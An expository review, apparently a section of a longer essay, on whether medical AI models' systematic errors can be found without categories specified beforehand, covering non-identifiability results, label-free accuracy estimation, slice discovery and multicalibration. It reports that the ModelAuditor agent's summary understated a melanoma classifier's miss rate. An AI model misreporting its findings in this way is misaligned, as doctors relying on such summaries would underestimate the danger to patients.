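*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) supports premise 2 with a small example. Half of the training data comes from each of two "environments", which can stand for two hospitals. Half of the patients have the disease. The model sees two features of each image, each either present or absent. A feature matches the diagnosis if it is present in a patient with the disease or absent in a patient without it. In the pooled data, feature 1 matches the diagnosis in 75% of patients and feature 2 in 85%.

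In world A, feature 1 is stable, matching the diagnosis in 75% of patients at every hospital. Feature 2 depends on local practice, as a chest drain or a marker on the image might. It matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients at the first hospital and 90% at the second.

In world B, feature 2 is stable and matches in 85% of patients everywhere. Feature 1 matches in 80% at the first hospital and 70% at the second.

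Within each hospital, the two features match independently of each other, so their percentages can be multiplied. At the first hospital in world A, for example, both features match in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of patients. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients from each hospital.

| Features that match | A, first hospital | A, second hospital | A, pooled | B, first hospital | B, second hospital | B, pooled |
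|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 675 | 1,275 | 680 | 595 | 1,275 |
| Only feature 1 | 150 | 75 | 225 | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| Only feature 2 | 200 | 225 | 425 | 170 | 255 | 425 |
| Neither | 50 | 25 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

The two pooled columns are identical, so a developer who has only the pooled data cannot tell which world the data came from, even with more patients or a better algorithm. In both worlds, the most accurate rule for these data is to follow feature 2, which is right for 1,700 of the 2,000 patients.

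A record of which hospital each patient came from is enough to tell the worlds apart. Feature 1 matches in 750 patients at each hospital in world A, but in 800 at one hospital and 700 at the other in world B. A developer in world A could then train a model to use only feature 1. That model would be right for 75% of patients at the two hospitals, while the model that depends on local practice would be right for 85%, so a developer who compared them on ordinary held-out data would choose the model that depends on local practice.

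### The same model at a third hospital

The following calculation, which is not in Lin and colleagues' paper, adds a third hospital to this example to work out what a self-check would show. At that hospital, the two features agree (both present or both absent) in only 30% of patients, compared with 67.5% in the training data.

Either world could produce this figure. In world A, feature 1 still matches the diagnosis in 75% of patients, and feature 2 now matches in only 10%. Both features match in 7.5% of patients and neither matches in 22.5%, which adds up to 30%. In world B, feature 2 still matches in 85%, and feature 1 now matches in 3 out of 14 patients, or about 21%. The share of patients in whom the features agree is then

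0.85 × 3/14 + 0.15 × 11/14 = 0.30.

The hospital's images are the same in both worlds. Of these images, 15% have both features, 15% have neither, 35% have only feature 1 and 35% have only feature 2.

Suppose the model follows feature 2 and bases its confidence on the pooled training data. When the features agreed in that data, they were right for 1,275 of 1,350 patients, so the model's confidence is 94% when they agree. When they differed, feature 2 was right for 425 of 650 patients, so the model's confidence is 65% when they differ. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 patients at the third hospital.

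| | Patients | Model's confidence | Right in world A | Right in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 300 | 94% | 75 (25%) | 182 (61%) |
| Features differ | 700 | 65% | 25 (4%) | 668 (95%) |
| All | 1,000 | 74% on average | 100 (10%) | 850 (85%) |

The model's average confidence is 74% in both worlds, but its accuracy is 10% in one and 85% in the other. No other way of estimating accuracy from the same data would be right in both worlds. An estimate halfway between the two accuracies, 47.5%, would be wrong by 37.5 percentage points in either world.

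Ranking cases by the model's confidence is unreliable too. The model's more confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones in world A, but less often in world B. A hospital in world B that rechecked the least confident answers would be checking the ones most likely to be right. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it would have to reverse the ranking in world B and keep it in world A.

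A novelty alarm could not distinguish the two worlds either. All four combinations of features were common in training, so no single image is unfamiliar. An alarm that compared groups of images would detect that the features agree less often than before, but it would go off in both worlds. Confirmed diagnoses for 20 patients would almost certainly show which world it is, since the model would be right for about two of them in world A and about 17 in world B.

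### Does every dataset have a second explanation?

Lin and colleagues generalise the example in their Theorem 1. They show that when data are pooled from several environments and only some features are stable, a different process could have produced exactly the same data, and in that process at least one of the unstable features would be stable.

The proof changes the order in which the process generates the data. World A starts with feature 1, generates the diagnosis from it, and then generates feature 2 from the diagnosis. A different process could start with feature 2, generate the diagnosis from that, and generate feature 1 last. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the features and *y* is the diagnosis, the rules of probability always allow

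P(*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*) = P(*x*₂) × P(*y* | *x*₂) × P(*x*₁ | *y*, *x*₂).

With the right probabilities at each step, the new process therefore gives the same pooled data as the old one.

The theorem holds even when the second process is implausible. If feature 1 is a white patch in the lung and feature 2 is the word "PORTABLE" in the corner, no doctor would believe that the word is the true sign of pneumonia, but the pixels and labels do not contain that medical knowledge. The theorem matters most for features about which doctors have no opinion, such as a faint texture that only the network detects.

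Lin and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the stable feature and its colour the unstable one, with the same percentages as in world A. In the other, colour was stable and shape was unstable, as in world B. In the test images, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage accuracy on those images.

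| Training method | Told the environments? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every environment, and it did well on both datasets. Each of the other methods failed badly on one of them, and nothing in the training results showed that they would fail. Ordinary training was 86.4% accurate on the first training set and 86.3% accurate on the second.

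The other two methods replace the missing information with an assumption. Learning from failures assumes that a simple model will pick up the unstable feature first, and gives more weight to the cases that such a model gets wrong. EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinary model, assuming that this model relies on the unstable feature. That assumption was good enough when shape was stable, and EIIL then did as well as the method that was given the environments. EIIL also helped on a real task, identifying the type of land cover in satellite images of Africa after training on other continents. It was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training.

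Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for data in the form of networks, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. They then propose assuming that the stable and the unstable feature differ, in every environment, in how closely they are related to the label. This would make a record of the environments unnecessary. They write that this assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

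The assumption, as stated, does not distinguish world A from world B, because both satisfy it and their pooled data are identical. The stable feature is the weaker one at both hospitals in world A (75% against 80% and 90%) and the stronger one at both hospitals in world B (85% against 80% and 70%). To tell the worlds apart, a developer would also have to know whether the stable feature is the stronger or the weaker one. Chen and colleagues' method still improved results by up to 30% on some of their datasets, so its assumptions may well be reasonable for those data.

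### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital might only want to know how accurate the model is on its own patients before anyone has confirmed their diagnoses. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is in general no easier than knowing which feature is stable. Proposition 1 in the paper assumes perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the new hospital's inputs. Even then, one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible relation between inputs and diagnoses at the new hospital.

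If two relations between inputs and diagnoses are possible at a hospital, some model will be more accurate under one than under the other. If only one is possible, anyone who knows it can calculate any model's accuracy and work out the best possible model for that hospital. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

Their example contrasts a change in disease frequency with a change in the mix of images. In a simpler version, a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At its original hospital, half of the patients have the disease, and the model flags 35% of all patients. At a new hospital, it flags only 15%.

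One explanation for the lower share of patients flagged, 15%, is that the disease is rarer at the new hospital. If 10% of patients there have it and the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the model flags 6% of patients correctly and 9% wrongly, and its accuracy is 87%. Another explanation is that fewer patients there have images that the model flags, but flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as their counterparts at the original hospital. In that case, 39% of patients have the disease and the model's accuracy is 72%.

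*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) measured how inaccurate performance estimates become when they assume the wrong cause for a change in the data. The model it tested predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded listening might fall because customers listen less, or because a database fault fills in zeros for people who are still listening. The study simulated each cause separately and then both together, and compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so it assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, so it assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges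 from 0 to 1.

| What really changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming that performance had not changed would have been better. Hospital records could easily have the same ambiguity, for example if a system stores a missing blood test as a zero.

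Some changes cannot be detected from the inputs. If a hospital starts to count borderline hearts as enlarged, the diagnoses change but the radiographs do not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated changes of this kind, in which only the relation between inputs and outcomes shifted, and every label-free measure it monitored changed by exactly zero.

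### How well the estimates do in practice

These results rule out a method that always works, but many real shifts do satisfy a method's assumptions. Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled cases from the original site. If the model is wrong on 15% of them, they find the confidence level that 15% of those cases fall below. They then estimate the error rate at a new site as the share of its cases below that level.

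In most of their tests on everyday photographs, satellite images, microscope images and text, the estimate was wrong by less than 6 percentage points on average. The estimate was less accurate when the test images showed new kinds of object within the familiar classes, much as patients might have a subtype of a disease that was missing from the training data. On four such collections, one version's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points when the kinds of object were the same as in training.

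*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adapts such methods to medical images with a tool called MOVAL. MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. The team tested it on images of skin lesions from seven outside collections, two sets of everyday images, and MRI scans from other scanners and hospitals.

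Averaged over the skin lesions and the everyday images, MOVAL's estimate of accuracy was off by only 3.1 points. But its estimates were off by 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 points for the share of positive predictions that were correct. These errors are serious for a diagnostic model, because overall accuracy can be high even if the model misses most cases of a rare disease. MOVAL did better at estimating the quality of outlines on MRI scans, where its average error was 3.4 points for the heart and 7.7 points for the prostate and brain lesions (on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct outline).

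Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues state that the tool assumes both sites follow the same labelling practice and have patients from similar populations with comparable patterns of disease. A hospital cannot confirm these conditions from the images alone. For more severe shifts, the researchers advise checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

Choosing between models may be easier than estimating the accuracy of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using labels from those hospitals. The correlation between this ranking and the true one was as high as 0.943, which means only one adjacent pair of models was in the wrong order. A ranking could help a hospital decide which model to install, but even the best of the six might miss a whole category of patient.

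Other methods estimate accuracy from how often different models agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong. It therefore combines the specialised model with a general one trained on much broader data, which usually gave better estimates than earlier methods. This approach is an exception to premise 1, because the general model adds information that was not in the specialised model's training data.

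### Hospitals that are too similar

In the two-hospital example, recording the hospital was enough to reveal the unstable feature because that feature matched the diagnosis at a different rate in each hospital. Suppose instead that feature 1 matched the diagnosis in 75% of patients at both hospitals and feature 2 in 85% at both. Both features would then look stable, although one might fail at a third hospital.

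Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a simplified mathematical model. If the unstable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, no number of cases can identify the stable ones. Otherwise, the number of cases needed from each environment is proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²).

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the data, *k* is how many of them are stable, *E* is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the unstable features differ between environments. With twice as many environments, a developer needs half as many cases from each, so the total stays the same. If the unstable features differ twice as much between environments, the developer needs a quarter as many cases from each environment.

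In the simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features the software identified from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%. The formula assumes that the data follow bell curves and all relations are linear, so it will not hold exactly for X-rays. Still, it suggests that a developer with images from nine similar teaching hospitals would learn more from a small clinic with different scanners and habits than from a tenth teaching hospital.

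### Dates and other side information

Researchers don't have to know in advance which hospitals or groups will matter if the data include other useful records. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses side information such as when or where each case was collected. It searches for the division of cases by this information that makes the model's features look as unstable as possible, then trains the model to avoid the unstable features.

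The side information has to meet two conditions. First, it must not help predict the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every unstable feature, there must be at least one way of using the side information to divide the cases into groups so that the feature's relation to the label differs between them. The date of a scan could meet both conditions if a hospital changed how it marks its images halfway through the year. It would fail the first condition if the disease was seasonal, because a scan from January would be more likely to show the disease than an identical scan from July. The patient's ward would often fail the first condition too, because some wards have sicker patients.

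Lin and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, their method finds the stable features if both conditions hold and fails otherwise. They also show that a division that gives every combination of input and label its own value breaks the first condition. Software therefore cannot use the training cases themselves as side information.

In one test, models were trained to recognise whether people in photographs were smiling, using data in which smiling was associated with gender. Ordinary training, which was not given anyone's gender, had an accuracy of 47.6% in the worst test setting. ZIN was not given gender either, but it was given other attributes, such as whether a person looked young or wore glasses. With one of these attributes it did no better than ordinary training, but its accuracy rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given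 each person's gender, did better still, reaching 75.0%.

### Guarantees for groups that nobody has named

Categories need to be specified even when there is no distribution shift. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies predictions given as a range, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points", for patients from the same population as the training data. A standard method can guarantee that 95% of these ranges will be correct on average. But they might be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are correct more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

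Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee correct ranges for at least 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, without anyone naming the groups. A crude way is to make the ranges wide enough to be correct for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fell on one group of 10%, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range. The team proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data. Ranges this wide would often not be useful.

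The problem becomes easier if someone restricts the groups in advance, for example to sets of patients who are similar by some chosen measure. The simpler the permitted groups, the easier the guarantee is to achieve. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) describes a related approach in which developers specify a family of rules for defining groups instead of listing the groups. Such a family might include every group that a small decision tree could define from the patient's records, such as women over 70 with diabetes. Multicalibration then requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, within a small error, for all of these groups, many of which overlap. But if the records do not show whether a patient has a chest drain, no rule in the family can pick out the patients without one.

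An intensive care study shows how much finding systematic errors depends on what the data include. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a system to silence false alarms about ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms would be genuine. On the official test set, the system silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones.

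The 5% limit is an average over all silenced alarms. Researchers could check it separately for the roughly 6% of alarms that had no usable pulse signal, because the data show whether a signal is present. But the public data do not identify the patient behind each alarm, so Syed and Yasaei could not calculate a similar limit for patients.

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes a method that makes medical predictions more reliable for subgroups without knowing patients' sensitive attributes, which is some evidence against the need for predefined categories. This is consistent with Barber and colleagues, because a method can help many groups without guaranteeing anything for all of them. But researchers still need to know who belongs to a particular subgroup to measure the improvement for it.

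### Confirmed diagnoses

Confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital reveal a model's errors directly, and surprisingly few may be enough. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 20 to 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones. They ran several models on all the cases and estimated how the models' scores are distributed for each true label. They then calculated how likely each unlabelled case was to have each label, and used these probabilities to estimate each model's performance.

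Across five datasets, including emergency and hospital records from Boston, the method reduced the error of the estimates to about a fifth of the error from using labelled cases alone. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so a hospital has to confirm diagnoses among its own patients and cannot reuse another hospital's labelled cases.

A sample large enough to give an accurate overall figure may still contain too few cases of a rare type to reveal a systematic failure. Suppose a model misses 5% of common cancers and 40% of a rare type that makes up 5% of all cancers. Among 100 confirmed cancers, it would miss about seven, including two of the rare type, and those seven would show no obvious pattern. Someone who already suspected a problem with the rare type could collect 100 cases of it and would find that the model missed about 40.

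Searching the labelled cases for groups with high error rates still requires someone to decide beforehand which properties can define a group. Without that restriction, the search can simply return all the patients the model misdiagnosed. They form a group with an error rate of 100%, but they may share no recognisable property that would help predict errors in future patients. Algorithms that search for high-error groups also depend on this choice, though it is often less explicit than a radiologist's list of categories.

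### What "specified beforehand" has to mean

Finding systematic errors does not always require a list of named categories. The claim that it requires categories specified beforehand is much more plausible if a specification can be any information missing from the training images and diagnoses that helps distinguish situations like worlds A and B.

| What someone supplies | What it makes possible | When it is not enough |
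|---|---|---|
| A list of categories | Comparing error rates between them | The list omits the category that fails |
| The hospital or scanner for each case | Finding features that are stable across sites | The unstable feature behaves the same at every site |
| Dates, places or other side information | Letting software infer the groups | The information itself predicts the disease, or the unstable feature does not vary with it |
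| A family of rules for forming groups | Checking many overlapping groups at once | The records do not contain the property that matters |
| An assumption about the kind of shift | Estimating accuracy without labels | A different kind of shift occurs |
| Confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital | Measuring accuracy directly | The sample has too few cases from the category that fails |

The categories must be specified before the check, but this can happen after training. One radiologist labelled chest drains after a model was finished and found that it missed many collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain.

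The theorems only rule out a self-check that is right in every possible situation, so a self-check may still be right in some. In world B, the model's average confidence was only 11 points below its true accuracy, and EIIL found the stable feature in one of two datasets without being given the environments. An algorithm needs no further help when the assumption built into it is correct.

"Unlikely" is a judgement about how often this happens in hospitals, not a mathematical result. It is based on cases in which researchers found the pattern only after adding information, by sorting missed cancers by the make of the mammography machine, labelling chest drains by hand, or measuring liver tumours from an expert's outlines. These cases may make the problem look worse than it is, because developers who notice a weakness through a model's confidence scores can fix it before release and may never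 publish it.

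## Can software discover the missing categories?

Software can find some groups of patients on which a model does badly without anyone naming the groups first, and it has sometimes found patterns its developers had not known about. This is the strongest objection to the claim that people must specify categories before systematic errors can be found. But each method relies on other information, usually correct diagnoses and some measure of which cases are alike, and it tends to miss groups that this information does not separate.

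### How slice discovery works

A slice is a group of cases that share some property. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices on which a model does badly, and most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Run the model on cases with known diagnoses and mark the wrong answers.
2. Turn each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar lists.
3. Group cases with similar embeddings, often favouring groups with many errors.
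4. Describe what the cases in each group have in common.
5. Have a person judge whether the description is right and whether the group matters.

Ideally, the collapsed lungs that a model misses would form a group, and a radiologist looking through it would notice that none of the patients had a chest drain.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a good reason to expect that software can discover missing categories. A network's answer depends only on its features. If two kinds of cancer had identical features, the network would miss the same share of both. A network that misses more of one kind must therefore have somewhat different features for the two, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier they are to separate.

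However, the two kinds may overlap a great deal. The Swiss mammography model missed far more of the cancers on Philips images than on images from other machines, but the cancers it missed may have had similar features on all the machines. Software might then group them as "faint cancers", which would not show that the make of machine mattered.

The first step also limits what the search can find, because it needs cases with confirmed diagnoses. A search of one hospital's cases cannot reveal a failure that occurs only at another. If the recorded diagnoses are wrong for a whole category and the model has learned the same mistake, the software counts the model's wrong answers as correct.

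### GEORGE and the lesions that needed a biopsy

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, first trains an ordinary network. It then uses the network's features to divide the cases with the same label, such as benign skin lesions, into clusters. Finally, it trains a new network to minimise the error on whichever cluster has the highest error, instead of the average error.

The team tested GEORGE on images of skin lesions and three collections of everyday images. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by up to 14 percentage points. The largest gain in the main results is 12.9 points, from 63.3% to 76.2%, on a task of telling land birds from water birds. Ordinary networks tend to rely on the background in this task, and so misclassify land birds photographed over water.

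The skin lesions provide the best evidence for the objection. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The labels did not record the patches, but the clusters separated images with and without them almost perfectly. In 60% of runs, the images without a patch also split into two clusters. In one, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in the other. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (2020), which describes the method, reports that some of the clusters reflected differences the team had not known about, and that the model did worst on the cluster with more biopsied lesions.

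For this medical task, the clusters were more useful for identifying the problem with these lesions than for fixing it. Retraining raised the AUROC for the biopsy group from 0.872 to 0.881, which is within the variation between runs, and a network trained with the true subgroups scored 0.876.

GEORGE sets the number of clusters automatically, but it assumes that each subgroup forms a compact cluster in the network's features. That assumption held less well for photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the model did poorly on blond men. The cluster that matched this group most closely contained 90% of the blond men, but they made up only 13% of it, so anyone looking through it would have seen mostly women. Accuracy was 95.7% overall and 59.1% in the worst cluster, which was a useful warning but understated the problem, because accuracy among blond men was only 41.1%.

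### Domino and descriptions in words

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added automatic descriptions. Their method takes its embeddings from a separate network trained on pairs of images and texts, which places a picture close to words that describe it. To decide which group *S* a case belongs to, Domino compares the values of

P(*S*) × P(*z* | *S*) × [P(*y* | *S*) × P(*ŷ* | *S*)]^γ,

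where *z* is the case's embedding, *y* its true label and *ŷ* the model's prediction. If γ were 0, only the embedding would matter. The team set γ to 10, which favours groups with one type of error, such as missed disease. Domino forms 25 groups and keeps those in which labels and predictions differ most. It then searches a list of phrases for the one closest to what distinguishes each group from other cases with the same label.

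The team tested Domino by planting known weaknesses in models. They made a subgroup rare in training, gave it wrong labels, or linked the diagnosis to something irrelevant. Domino found 36% of the 1,235 planted weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. About four-fifths of the tests used everyday photographs, and most of the rest used chest radiographs. On the photographs, its top phrase described the right group in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of weakness.

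The 36% may understate Domino's ability, because a trained model can have real weaknesses besides the planted one. But each planted weakness was a category someone had already labelled, so the test could not measure how well Domino finds categories nobody has thought of. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

### XRM and the feature learned first

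Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, search the training data for cases that contradict a shortcut. Their method, XRM, trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and trains each to repeat the other's confident mistakes. When one network gives a wrong answer to a case it has not trained on, XRM may replace the true label with that answer. If there are two possible labels and the network's confidence is *p*, the probability of replacement is 2*p* − 1, or 80% when confidence is 90%.

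This makes both networks rely more and more on whatever feature they learned first. If that feature is a shortcut, they mostly make mistakes on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. XRM puts the cases the networks get wrong in one group and the rest in another. Another algorithm then trains a new model to do well on both groups.

XRM sorts cases into groups using only the cases and their labels. Across two image and two text collections, accuracy on the worst subgroup averaged 80.4% with XRM's groups, 80.6% with groups labelled by people, and 67.3% with no group information.

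Pezeshki and colleagues also tested when XRM fails, using coloured digits like those in Lin and colleagues' earlier experiment. Colour is easier to learn than shape. The table shows accuracy on test images in which the unstable feature had become misleading.

| Match with the label in the pooled training data | Stable feature | Ordinary training | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
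| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helped when the stable feature was harder to learn than the unstable one and hurt when it was easier. The pooled training data are indistinguishable between the first two rows, and also between the last two. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore state that a developer cannot tell from the training data alone whether to use XRM or ordinary training. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) acknowledge in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that their method, EIIL, depends on a similar assumption.

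Assuming that a model learns the shortcut first is often reasonable in medicine, since chest drains and printed letters are easy to detect. But some real signs of disease are also easy to detect, such as a large pool of fluid around the lung. XRM could train a model to rely less on that sign, and a doctor would have to recognise the mistake.

### Do people understand the groups?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can draw correct conclusions from groups discovered by software. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of everyday photographs that a model had checked for particular objects. The groups came from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot. For comparison, participants also saw random samples of the model's errors. For each group, they described where they thought the model did badly.

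The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. Participants were right more often when they had seen groups the software had discovered than when they had seen random errors.

But a description that fitted more of the images in a group was not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, 20 missed cases of pneumonia might all come from patients over 80, but the model might have found hundreds of other cases in patients that age. "Patients over 80" would then fit the group perfectly and still be wrong about which cases the model tends to miss. Different participants also often described the same group differently. Radiologists might do better with medical images, but they too would need to check their descriptions against cases outside the group.

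### Results on medical images

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used slice discovery to find groups of chest radiographs on which a model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Comparing patients by their recorded attributes revealed no group that weak. The discovered groups corresponded to visual features of the images, not patient demographics.

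In skin images, the same study found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was 5% accurate, so it must have misclassified nearly 700 benign lesions as malignant. A hospital that knew about this group could avoid many unnecessary referrals, but it would not have found the group from a list of categories based on the patients' records.

Olesen et al. (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used slice discovery to explain an already visible gap in a pneumothorax model's performance between men and women. They found that the model's reliance on chest drains can account for the gap. An audit by sex would have detected the gap but not its cause.

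In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) measured how much the search depends on the information it receives. They planted three weaknesses in chest radiograph models. In one, medical devices such as tubes were associated with the absence of pneumothorax. In another, side views made up only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart. In the third, 30% of the frontal images with a finding had the wrong label. They then ran a version of Domino on the images, the written reports, the metadata (technical records such as view direction) or combinations of these.

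The table shows what share of the ten most typical images in the best group had the planted property. The last row shows the share among all the model's errors, without any grouping.

| Information used | Devices | Side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
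| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata gave by far the best result for side views because it records the view, so simply comparing error rates by view would probably also have revealed the problem. Using the images alone still more than doubled the share, from 0.30 to 0.62, so the software did discover this category without a record of the view. For wrong labels, grouping by image was no better than looking at all the errors together.

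These results are somewhat optimistic because Liu and colleagues formed up to five groups and reported only the one that best matched the planted weakness. A hospital would not know which group to choose. The descriptions also needed interpretation. For the frontal images, the software returned the word "portable", which helps only someone who knows that portable machines take frontal views.

### False alarms from searching many groups

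A search through enough groups will find some on which the model appears to perform badly just by chance. Suppose a hospital records 20 yes-or-no attributes for each patient, such as whether the patient smokes or is over 70. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair defines four groups, such as smokers over 70, for a total of 760. If the model is equally accurate for all of them and the hospital tests each at the 5% level, it should expect about 38 false alarms. With three attributes at a time, there are 9,120 groups and about 456 false alarms.

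The hospital could use a stricter level, 0.05/760 or about 0.00007, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. It would then need about three times as many cases to detect a given difference as reliably as before. Or it could retest the suspicious groups on new patients. It should expect only about two of the 38 false alarms to pass a second test at the 5% level.

Neither remedy helps much with very small groups. If two unrelated attributes each apply to 10% of patients, about one patient in 100 has both. A test set with 200 cancers would contain about two from patients with both attributes, too few to tell whether the model often misses cancers in that group.

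When software forms groups from images, there is no fixed number of tests to correct for. Domino also uses the model's errors to form its groups, so a high error rate among the same cases proves little. The best safeguard is to test the groups on new labelled cases. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for models that locate objects in photographs, instead has a language model suggest weaknesses and then checks them statistically against the object-locating model's errors.

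### Multicalibration

Developers can avoid both naming a few groups and searching without limits. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, the approach mentioned earlier that makes a model's probabilities accurate for every group in a family fixed in advance. For each group and each predicted probability *v*, the condition is roughly

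|*v* − average true probability among members given *v*| ≤ α,

where α is the permitted error.

The algorithm searches for a group and a predicted probability that break this condition, corrects the predictions for those patients, and repeats until it finds no more such cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients all had a predicted probability of 90%. If the family of groups included "unusual presentation", the algorithm could lower the prediction to about 62% for patients with that presentation and raise it to about 97% for the others.

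Adding groups is surprisingly cheap. In a simple version of the analysis, the number of labelled cases needed is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. A million groups therefore require only about twice as many cases as 760. Small groups are expensive, because halving γ multiplies the requirement by 64, although Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this formula. They also prove that the correction need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

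Multicalibration does address the complaint that nobody can list every category, but the data must still show which patients belong to the group that matters. A family of rules that read the pixels could include "no chest drain", but searching such a rich family can be computationally very hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also explain that no method can protect every possible subgroup using a small sample, because that would essentially require perfect predictions. The guarantee covers patients like those in the labelled sample, and a new hospital's patients may differ.

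### Auditing agents and simulated scanners

Software can also look for weaknesses by altering the test images. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, which uses a language model to plan such tests. The user describes where the diagnostic model will operate, and ModelAuditor chooses from 22 alterations, including changes in brightness, zoom and image compression. An audit takes under 10 minutes and costs less than $0.50.

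Modest changes in brightness lowered the sensitivity of a melanoma classifier meant for smartphone cameras from 0.59 to 0.47. ModelAuditor's summary for the user was that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas in typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half. The measurements were useful, but a doctor who read only the summary would have underestimated the danger.

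Kuhn and Buettner also retrained models on the kinds of alteration that ModelAuditor recommended. They report that this recovered only 15% to 25% of the performance lost on tissue slides, chest radiographs and skin images from hospitals or clinics outside the training data. It still worked better than retraining on a standard set of alterations, which made the skin models worse. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated changes can never be exhaustive. A newer language model might choose better from the catalogue, but no alteration in the catalogue would turn a patient with a chest drain into one without.

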